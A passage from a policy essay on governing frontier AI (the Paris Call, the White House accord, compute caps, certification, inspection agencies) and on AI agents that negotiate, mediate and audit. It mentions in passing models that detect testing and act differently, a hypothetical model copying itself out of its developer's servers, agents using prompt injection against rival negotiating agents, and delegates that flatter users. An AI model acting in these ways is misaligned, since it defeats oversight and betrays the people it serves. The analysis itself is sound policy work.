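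The summit also discussed how to divide the costs. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, but it gives no figures. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Governments that own few chips have little reason to help enforce rules that mainly preserve other countries' lead. Shared computing power could give them a reason, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for China and India, if somebody pays for it.

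### The Paris Call and the White House accord

Governments and companies both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), has six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

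The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating models and agree to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format. Developers commit to being able to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. These commitments would help against ignorance and mistrust. But developers have to support external evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agree only to explore whether a mechanism for sharing incident reports would help. The declaration sets no deadlines, common limit on risk or penalties. The French group CeSIA complained that it had no means of enforcement.

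The French and Dutch governments' versions of the statement call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification", while the Canadian version leaves out verification. The Canadian version may just be an earlier draft, since Canada noted that signatories were still joining and the statement was being updated. Neither version specifies who would carry out verification or what they would check.

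On 29 September the chief executives of Google and Meta, along with leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, joined President Donald Trump in a separate voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that each company would set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them and create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

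Trump also said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). The accord's terms do not quite support this. Each auditor reports to the board of the company it has audited, so a rival learns nothing unless the company publishes the report. The accord could show directors that their managers have been careless, which is worthwhile, but it gives developers no better reason to trust each other. Publishing a short version of every audit in the same format would fix that fairly easily.

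### The coordination gap

Most of these rules aim to prevent accidents. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, asks what would happen if prevention failed. Suppose a model copied itself out of its developer's servers but did nothing else. The developer would have rules about when to raise the alarm, but wouldn't know what cloud providers, power companies, governments or other developers would do next. They would all have to work out their responses during the crisis.

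Mengesha explains the gap as a public-goods problem. Better preparation would benefit nearly everyone, but the burden would fall on those who had to slow down or keep staff on standby. Companies also gain from staying vague, because a published plan limits what they can later negotiate with regulators and competitors.

Other fields have found ways to prepare. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a standard scale for nuclear incidents, so people don't have to argue about terms during one. In the United States, designated agencies bring together the operators of each kind of critical infrastructure.

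Mengesha proposes a registry for AI. A public authority would publish scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps. It might find that a developer was counting on a cloud company to cut off an escaped model within an hour, while the cloud company planned to wait for a court order. Participants with good plans could receive lighter regulation, public computing power or government contracts. A company could also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

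The proposal is sensible, but Mengesha misinterprets one piece of evidence for it. The paper attributes the collapse of cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments to uncertainty about what others would do, but those players had already announced their plans, and each still gained by holding back. So a registry of plans should help parties who would act if they knew others would, but the bond matters much more than the plan for parties who would rather leave the work to others.

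The bond is calculated in the same way as the fine. If acting would cost a company $50 million, and there is a 50 percent chance that the authority could prove that it should have acted, the bond must exceed $100 million. Mengesha hopes that openness may be enough without legal commitments, but also warns that companies may file plans they cannot or will not carry out. An unannounced exercise would test whether a company can carry out its plan, but it is harder to know beforehand whether it will.

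### Limiting the largest training runs

A treaty could forbid anyone to train a model with more than a set amount of computation. It would directly address the race between developers, because a developer would no longer have to outspend rivals bound by the same limit. Its members would need to verify how many advanced chips each country has, where they are and what they are used for.

The first two are feasible for large sites. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁷ operations would then keep 100,000 chips busy for 289 days and use about as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. Inspectors could find such a site from satellite images, power supplies and chip sales. But they could not tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. A developer might also divide a run among ten smaller sites.

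In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what the chips were doing. They would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model in training, and inspectors would later rerun parts of the training from the developer's records to see whether they got the same fingerprints. The method would require trusted hardware and access to closely guarded records. It is still a proposal, so inspectors under a treaty signed now could check for large numbers of chips much better than they could check how the chips were used.

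Progress in training methods would make the limit harder to enforce. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a developer could train a model as capable as today's limit allows with one-eighth of the computation. To keep the same abilities out of reach, members would have to lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would need only 12,500 chips for the same 289 days, and inspectors could more easily miss it.

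Dasdan judges AI less favourable than successful arms-control cases on most of eight dimensions, though his ratings are qualitative. A limit on computation deliberately targets something that inspectors can partly count, but it helps only while computation remains a good guide to danger.

### Certification tied to market access

A government could also require a certificate before a company sells access to a model. It could then withhold the certificate, as Montreal's members withheld trade from non-members. If a market supplied 20 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, a 30-day ban there would cost the company about $1.1 billion, more than a thousand times RAISE's first fine. The company would also have trouble hiding sales made without a certificate.

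Inspectors would have to verify that the model on sale is the one they tested, and that their tests reveal whether it is dangerous. Confirming that the model is the same is mostly an engineering task. Inspectors can record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and check it against the copy on the company's servers. Every update changes the fingerprint, so the rules must specify which updates need a new test. Verifying that the tests reveal danger is much harder, because current tests cannot rule out every serious danger and a model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

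Certification also does not cover what happens before a sale. A developer could use an uncertified model internally to speed up its research, which may be the most valuable use in a race. New York's quarterly summaries cover such models, but only through the company's own assessment. Anyone can copy a model with openly published weights, and the Paris Call acknowledges that users may remove its safeguards, so certifying the original would provide little information about the version people end up using.

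### An international inspection agency

An agency like the IAEA could check compliance with either scheme. It would address unchecked conduct, and it would reduce mistrust if its staff were competent and no single country controlled them. Guterres compares AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, industries that earned trust because governments held them to account. Nuclear inspectors, however, can weigh and count the material they look for. An AI agency would need access to data centres, training records and unreleased models, and it would have to protect secrets worth billions of dollars.

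Random visits could work well against slow violations. If inspectors have a 5 percent chance of visiting a site in any month, and would recognise an illegal run when they saw it, they have a 40 percent chance of catching one that lasts ten months. With a 15 percent monthly chance of a visit, this rises to 80 percent. If better methods shorten the run to three months, inspectors visiting at the 5 percent rate have only a 14 percent chance of catching it. The agency also can't visit sites it doesn't know about.

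Today's institutes could supply some of the staff and testing methods for an inspection agency, but they lack a right of entry and work mostly at the invitation of companies in friendly countries. The agency could begin by inspecting declared data centres and checking whether their chips match sales records, which would require less access than testing the models. It might then build a record of keeping secrets before asking to see anything more sensitive.

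### Beginning with a few willing parties

Mengesha considers a global agreement unrealistic while rival governments distrust one another, and recommends starting with domestic registries, pairs of countries or groups of companies. Their procedures need not be identical, but should be compatible so that these smaller arrangements can join up later.

Whether a small group can succeed depends on what its members agree to do. Suppose a developer that reports its incidents in full loses 1 unit through embarrassment and staff time, and each other member gains information worth 0.5. In a group of four where everyone reports, each member gains 1.5 and loses 1, so all of them benefit. If the members keep the reports among themselves, outsiders have a reason to join. A pause gives outsiders a reason to stay out, because they can use the time to overtake the developers that have stopped.

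A member could still hide its own incidents and read everyone else's, which would leave it with 1.5 instead of 0.5. So the group has to verify that reports are complete. Auditors can compare a sample of a company's internal records with what it told the others, and employees and victims can report what it left out. These methods already exist, but they cannot uncover an incident the company never noticed.

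The signatories of the Paris Call include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, so they would make a reasonable first group for incident reports. But they would be poorly suited to slowing the race, because they do not include Google, Meta, China or the United States. There are few frontier developers, so an agreement to slow down might need only a few parties, but nearly all of those developers would have to join.

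### Power, incumbents, delay and the wrong rule

Critics first object that these institutions could concentrate power. A government that can block an unsafe model can also block one it dislikes for political reasons, or demand favours in exchange for approval. Governments already have some of this power. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the United States used an export-control order to deny non-citizens access to two Anthropic models. Under the White House accord, Trump was to choose its overseer. An international agency with copies of every frontier model would be an even more attractive target for thieves and ambitious officials. Separating those who test models from those who license them, publishing reasons and allowing appeals to a court would reduce the danger. These safeguards would also slow decisions, so an agency would need a narrow emergency power.

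Rules can **protect incumbents**. If certification costs $20 million, it would take about 0.03 percent of a developer's annual revenue of $68 billion, but 40 percent of a revenue of $50 million. California and New York avoid much of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. Companies' influence over the rules is harder to deal with. CSIS finds that the same few companies advised legislators nearly everywhere, and that modest bills resembling industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed. This may be partly because legislators chose rules that companies could follow. The finding also means that agreement between several laws is weak evidence that their standards are high enough.

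**Delay** also does harm, since patients wait longer for treatments that AI might help to find, and users lose other benefits. Suppose a disaster would do 50 times as much harm as a year of those benefits does good. A year's delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 2 percentage points. The year of research in the earlier example cut the risk from 20 to 10 percent, which is well above that threshold, but a delay isn't worthwhile if researchers learn nothing during it. An agreement to wait should therefore specify the work its members will do in the meantime.

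The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports a split within the industry. Some executives with ties to OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have called for slower development, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. Nvidia sells the chips, so a slowdown could cost it sales even if every developer preferred one. That would be a distributive conflict, which better monitoring of the developers would not settle.

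Finally, governments may agree too early on the **wrong rule**. The state laws in California and New York apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three such models in May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. None was from Anthropic, although its Mythos model had alarmed the White House a month earlier. The list may be incomplete because developers often keep these figures secret, but then the public cannot tell whom the laws cover. Critics of an earlier California bill warned that a fixed threshold could catch routine work and miss smaller models that used computation more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

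Governments could instead regulate large AI companies, the way they regulate banks and insurers, rather than individual models. Another paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends this because rules based on a model's features may quickly go out of date. This approach would suit today's concentrated industry, but a test based on revenue would miss a well-funded laboratory that built a powerful model before selling anything.

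Mengesha replies that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions learn by operating. That is convincing for incident reports and joint exercises, which members can easily revise. It is less convincing for a limit on computation or a licensing system, because companies will make investments that depend on the rule and then defend it. The EU can apply its strictest duties to a smaller model without amending the law, and members of the Montreal Protocol could tighten their limits by a two-thirds vote. A treaty on AI would need a similar power to adjust its limit from the beginning, and a date on which the limit expires unless members renew it.

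## Using AI to reach and keep agreements

Governments and companies could also use AI to negotiate agreements, whether about AI itself, emissions or a shared lake, and to check that others keep them. People disagree about how much this would help.

In *Superintelligence is not the answer to climate change*, Friedman (2026) expects little help from AI. He calls climate change a "willpower problem", so a superintelligence could only repeat known advice. He imagines that the world spends $15 trillion on one and asks it in 2035 how to stop warming. It replies that people have had the plan since the early 2020s, which is to invest more than $6 trillion a year in climate action.

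Others expect systems much smarter than humans to make today's institutional difficulties obsolete within a few decades. A more specific version of this view is that many agreements fail because finding partners, learning what they want and checking what they do takes too much time and effort, and that AI will make all of this easy.

Friedman is right that climate talks don't lack a plan, but he treats AI only as an adviser. Saying that governments lack "willpower" also doesn't explain why they hold back. A government may distrust other governments, be unable to see what they are doing, or be protecting an industry. AI might help with distrust and poor information, but it would not eliminate the industry's losses.

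### Wentworth's case that information is what's missing

In *Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems*, John Wentworth (2019) lists coordination failures among people who wanted to cooperate. When the United States invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army held one side of the island and the marines the other, and their radios were incompatible. An officer who needed to reach the other side had to walk to a pay phone and call through Fort Bragg, in the United States. Biologists have data problems that econometricians know how to solve, but the two groups rarely meet and use different words for the same things.

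In such cases people don't know whom to talk to, can't reach them, or don't share a language. Wentworth points out that a dictator could help two people meet in New York by announcing a place and time, but couldn't tell a small company which of 300 million Americans would like its doilies. Each such problem is also rare, and often nobody involved knows there is anything to gain, so someone else has to look for opportunities.

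The search takes a lot of work because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of organisations. A thousand organisations form 499,500 pairs. If one person spent an hour on each pair, the search would take about 250 years of full-time work. If an AI system could do the same work for a cent a pair, the search would cost about $5,000.

One reader objected that nothing in the post justified the word "usually", and that conflicting goals and distrust are often the reason people lack information. Wentworth replied that people now deal with more partners and meet each one less often, which reduces both trust and understanding. He still thought most real coordination problems would be solved if the right two or three people talked in a room for a day.

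He chose cases where everyone wanted the same result, so his examples show that information problems are common, but not that they are the usual kind. The herdsmen on Hardin's pasture would each still gain by adding an animal however long they talked, and the negotiators in Antalya had about two weeks together.

### Bargaining among thousands of people

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and its neighbours could settle their dispute privately. Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, suggests that AI agents could make it cheap enough. Each person would have an agent that knew their preferences and made small deals on their behalf. If a child on your street had asthma, for example, your agent could charge diesel lorries a fee to drive past, and a lorry's agent would pay or choose another route. *The Coasean Singularity?* also expects agents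 to greatly reduce the cost of bargaining. Obadia (2026) bases a research programme at the British funding agency ARIA on this idea.

Suppose a factory's smoke does $30 of damage a year to each of 10,000 households, and a filter would cost $100,000 a year. The households could pay $10 each and still be $20 better off. But if reaching an agreement costs $50 per household, the bargaining would cost $500,000, far more than the $200,000 they stand to gain. At $1 per household, it would cost only $10,000.

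Fast negotiation between AI agents doesn't necessarily solve a collective action problem. Krier says that the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition in a nanosecond and solve theirs instantly, but an agent that served only its own household would let the others pay for the filter, because the filter cleans everybody's air. The agents could promise to pay only if enough others did, which would protect them from wasting money but not remove the incentive to stay out.

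If the households had a legal right to clean air instead, the factory would need every household's consent, so any one of them could demand a fortune. Krier proposes having residents join a club that makes a single offer, and charging a fee to those who habitually name absurd prices. He acknowledges that the law must first decide who holds the right, and that this decision affects who ends up richer.

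Cheap bargaining works better where each deal benefits only the people who make it. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, count about 280 licensing deals between copyright owners and AI companies by April 2026. News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million, but a blogger whose work is worth $20 to an AI company cannot hire a lawyer to sell it. Jurcys and Fenwick propose that AI agents negotiate access, credit and payment on creators' behalf. Free-riding is not the obstacle here, because a blogger who makes no deal receives nothing.

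### Delegates, mediators and auditors

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes tools for more complicated bargains. In automated negotiation, each party has an AI delegate, which reads the relevant documents and asks the party about its priorities. The delegates talk through a neutral mediator, which can hear private information without passing it on. The mediator searches for terms that everyone might accept, and each delegate brings a proposal back to its party and explains the downsides of holding out for more.

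The parties still have a reason to lie about their limits. Suppose a seller would accept $40, a buyer would pay $60, and the mediator splits the difference at $50. If the buyer claims a limit of $46, the price falls to $43. But if the seller's true minimum is $50, the same lie prevents a deal that would have benefited both. Forethought notes that impossibility theorems rule out a mediator that finds most good deals and never rewards lying, so designers can only make lies less profitable or harder to plan.

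An online essay, *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational*, sketches a mediator for two AI laboratories that would both like to slow down but are afraid to admit it:

1. Both laboratories approve the mediator's code and instructions, which run on secure hardware that even its owner cannot look inside.
2. Each sends an encrypted statement of what it would accept, such as a six-month pause if the other also pauses.
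3. A language model compares the statements and looks for terms that satisfy both.
4. It reports either that a deal is possible, with the minimum conditions, or that it is not.
5. If there is no deal, the system deletes everything.

Nobody has tested this design, and a failed attempt would reveal more than the essay acknowledges. With only two laboratories, each would know that the other had blocked the deal. A laboratory could also discover its rival's limit by proposing pauses of twelve, six and then three months until one succeeded. To prevent this, the parties would have to restrict the number of attempts.

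Forethought's **confidential monitoring** is a way to check whether the parties keep an agreement after they sign it. Two organisations jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor examines one organisation's records, asks for anything that seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions and how sure it is that it saw everything. It then deletes the records. A developer could use this to show a rival that it had kept to a pause, without revealing its research to them.

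Such an auditor would have to be very accurate. In a group of 100 members with ten cheats, an auditor that catches 90 percent of cheats but also accuses 5 percent of honest members would accuse nine cheats and four or five honest members. About a third of its accusations would be false. Forethought considers this technology more difficult than the others and suggests trying it first on financial accounts, legal disclosure and supply chains.

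### Which obstacles these tools could remove

| Obstacle | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| **Partners who never meet** | Search for matches | People who don't want a deal |
| **Disagreement over shares** | Find trades across several subjects | Each side's wish for a larger share |
| **Private information** | Compare secret limits without revealing them | Some reason to lie |
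| **Promises nobody believes** | Hold money and release it when a party delivers | Governments that no court can compel |
| **Conduct nobody can check** | Audit confidential records | Hidden or faked records |
| **Decision rules that let a few block the rest** | Predict how a different rule would work | Members who would lose their veto |
| **A party that gains from having no deal** | Calculate what compensation it would need | Refusal, if nobody will pay that much |

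Suppose an oil exporter would lose 10 from a climate agreement that brings the other parties 15. A mediator might find a payment of between 10 and 15 that leaves everyone better off. If the others gain only 6, no such payment exists, however intelligent the mediator is. Knowing this early would still help, because the others could stop weakening the text to win the exporter's signature.

Krier accepts two similar limits. Bargaining does not work with someone who intends to release a pathogen, so the state has to stop them. Rulers can also break their promises, because nobody enforces contracts against them. Krier hopes public records of every bargain would make broken promises more embarrassing, but embarrassment is a weak penalty for a government that controls the courts.

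### An AI mediator for political arguments

The best-known test of an AI mediator used an earlier generation of models. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) worked with 5,734 adults in the UK. In groups of about five, each person privately wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted possible group statements, another predicted how each person would rank them, and a simulated election chose the best. Participants then ranked and criticised the statements, and the system revised them.

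In 75 groups, an extra member with some training and the promise of a bonus acted as a human mediator. Participants preferred the AI's statement to the human's 56 percent of the time.

The groups also became less divided. The gap between the percentage of members who agreed with a proposal and the percentage who disagreed grew by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. The gap did not grow when people only read one another's opinions. However, the mediation process may matter more than the use of AI, because opinions converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won.

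Another 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, discussed nine questions over three weeks. Their opinions shifted in a consistent direction on five of the questions, but did not shift on Brexit.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* warns that the model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English, making their simulated votes less accurate. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in deliberation. A more basic limit for negotiators is that nobody in these groups had to give anything up for what they endorsed. The study shows that AI can find words that people with different opinions will accept, but not that it can get a country to close its coal mines.

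### When AI agents deal with one another

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents, all running on the small model GPT-4o-mini, held about 120,000 negotiations over purchases, rents and jobs. Friendly agents reached agreement more often, and so gained more overall when there were several issues to trade. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, friendly agents got less and dominant ones got more. Fearon found the same trade-off between governments, where holding out brings a better share but also a greater risk of no deal.

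*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents cooperate when each would gain by cheating. Six models played four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and each was told to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 percent means everyone defected and 100 percent means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the result after a simulation in which users kept switching to the models that scored best.

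| Rule added to the games | Share of the possible gain | After users switched models |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7% | 2% |
| **New partners, whose past conduct is visible** | 32% | Not measured |
| **The same, with the records of past partners too** | 23% | Not measured |
| **Repeated rounds with the same partner** | 59% | 99% |
| **A mediator that can act for the players** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts with payments between players** | 80% | 100% |

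In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A contract could make a defector pay 2 to a player who cooperated. Defecting against a cooperator would then bring 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector would bring 2 instead of 0, so cooperating would be better whatever the other player did. A mediator instead cooperates on behalf of both players if both hand it their decisions, but defects for a player who does so alone, so neither player can exploit the other by staying out.

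The results are evidence against the idea that intelligence alone produces cooperation. Without an added rule, the newer models nearly always defected, while the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. With the right rule, the newer models identified cooperation as the more rewarding choice.

But the experimenters enforced the contracts, and governments have no one to do that for them. Repeated play needs no enforcer, but it reached 99 percent only after users had abandoned the models that did badly. Nobody can replace an uncooperative country. Tewolde and colleagues also prove that these rules can sustain cooperation if every player prefers it to an equilibrium of the original game, but the proof does not cover a player who is better off without a deal. Even where the proof applies, universal defection remains an equilibrium.

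Imas and Krishnan likewise found that agents need institutions. They gave each agent one good and a wish for another, and let the agents barter. Once there were 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. A central planner helped slightly. The agents could issue IOUs, but these never became money, even though the models could explain why money would help. When Imas and Krishnan provided an exchange that used money, every agent got what it wanted.

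A fishing simulation in MIT Media Lab's *Intelligence is in the interaction* had a similar result. Agents using an ordinary messaging system emptied the sea, as human players often do. With the same incentives but a different coordination system, they caught 4,480 fish instead of 3,454 and earned $44,100 instead of $25,324, because the fish had time to recover.

### Better agents for those who can pay

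In December 2025, Anthropic let AI agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 volunteers, each with $100 to spend, and then bargained for them without checking back with them. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Anthropic also ran copies of the market in which some people had a stronger model, Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Participants rated the deals equally fair whichever model had made them. Of 28 people who had each model once, 11 preferred the results they got with the weaker one.

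The participants were colleagues trading small items, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other markets. Still, people who can't tell they are losing will not ask for a better agent. A poor country negotiating with a rich one could have the same problem, with much more at stake. Krier suggests public vouchers for basic agents, but a basic agent may not be enough against the best one available.

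### Agents that rush for the same thing

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied agents that repeatedly decide whether to request a unit of a scarce resource, such as energy or computing power. The agents often did worse than if they had flipped coins.

Suppose 100 electric cars share a station with 50 charging points. If each car's agent flips a coin to decide whether to go, more than 60 cars will arrive only about 2 percent of the time. If the agents use similar models and the same data, they may all predict a quiet station and send all 100 cars. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) finds that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm depends on the capacity per agent. A booking system or a price that rises with demand would address the overcrowding more directly than better agents would.

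Making communication easier can also destroy information. One reader of Krier's essay observed that AI lets applicants send many tailored CVs, which makes it harder for employers to see who wants the job. The same could happen in diplomacy. In Fearon's model, a country shows that it can do without a deal by enduring the losses that delay brings. If AI agents can haggle without such losses, a long refusal is much weaker evidence that the country can do without a deal.

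### Secret deals and mediators nobody can trust

The tools that would help developers keep a pause could also help companies fix prices. Cartels tend to break down because members secretly undercut one another, and a confidential auditor would reveal the cheating to other members while keeping the cartel hidden from the police. Forethought also lists crime rings and coups among the dangers. It would still build some of these tools, because it thinks others will build them anyway, with less care. It prefers kinds that are harder to abuse, such as open discussions that anyone can inspect. A competition authority could also require companies to register any agreement that an AI auditor monitors.

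The mediator may be **biased or open to manipulation**. In the negotiation competition, some agents succeeded through prompt injection, hiding instructions in a message so that the other side's model would obey them. A party could try the same on a mediator that knew everyone's secrets. *Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational* suggests requiring several different models to agree, but models that learned from similar data may share the same bias. Secure hardware can prove which program is running, but not that the program's judgement is fair.

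According to Forethought, the security that high-stakes negotiations need does not yet exist, and nobody knows how to make an AI delegate serve a person's real interests instead of flattering them. An agreement to slow AI down would be meant to give researchers time to solve such problems, so its negotiators could not assume they were already solved. They could use AI to draft texts and search for trades, as long as people checked the results, but they would be unwise to let AI decide alone whether a rival had cheated.

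Forethought recommends starting where mistakes do little harm, such as in setting an office's temperature. It also suggests giving an AI arbitrator the same evidence as human arbitrators in real disputes, while only the human decision counts. After a few hundred cases, both sides would know how often the AI and the human arbitrators disagreed, and whether the AI tended to favour the richer party.
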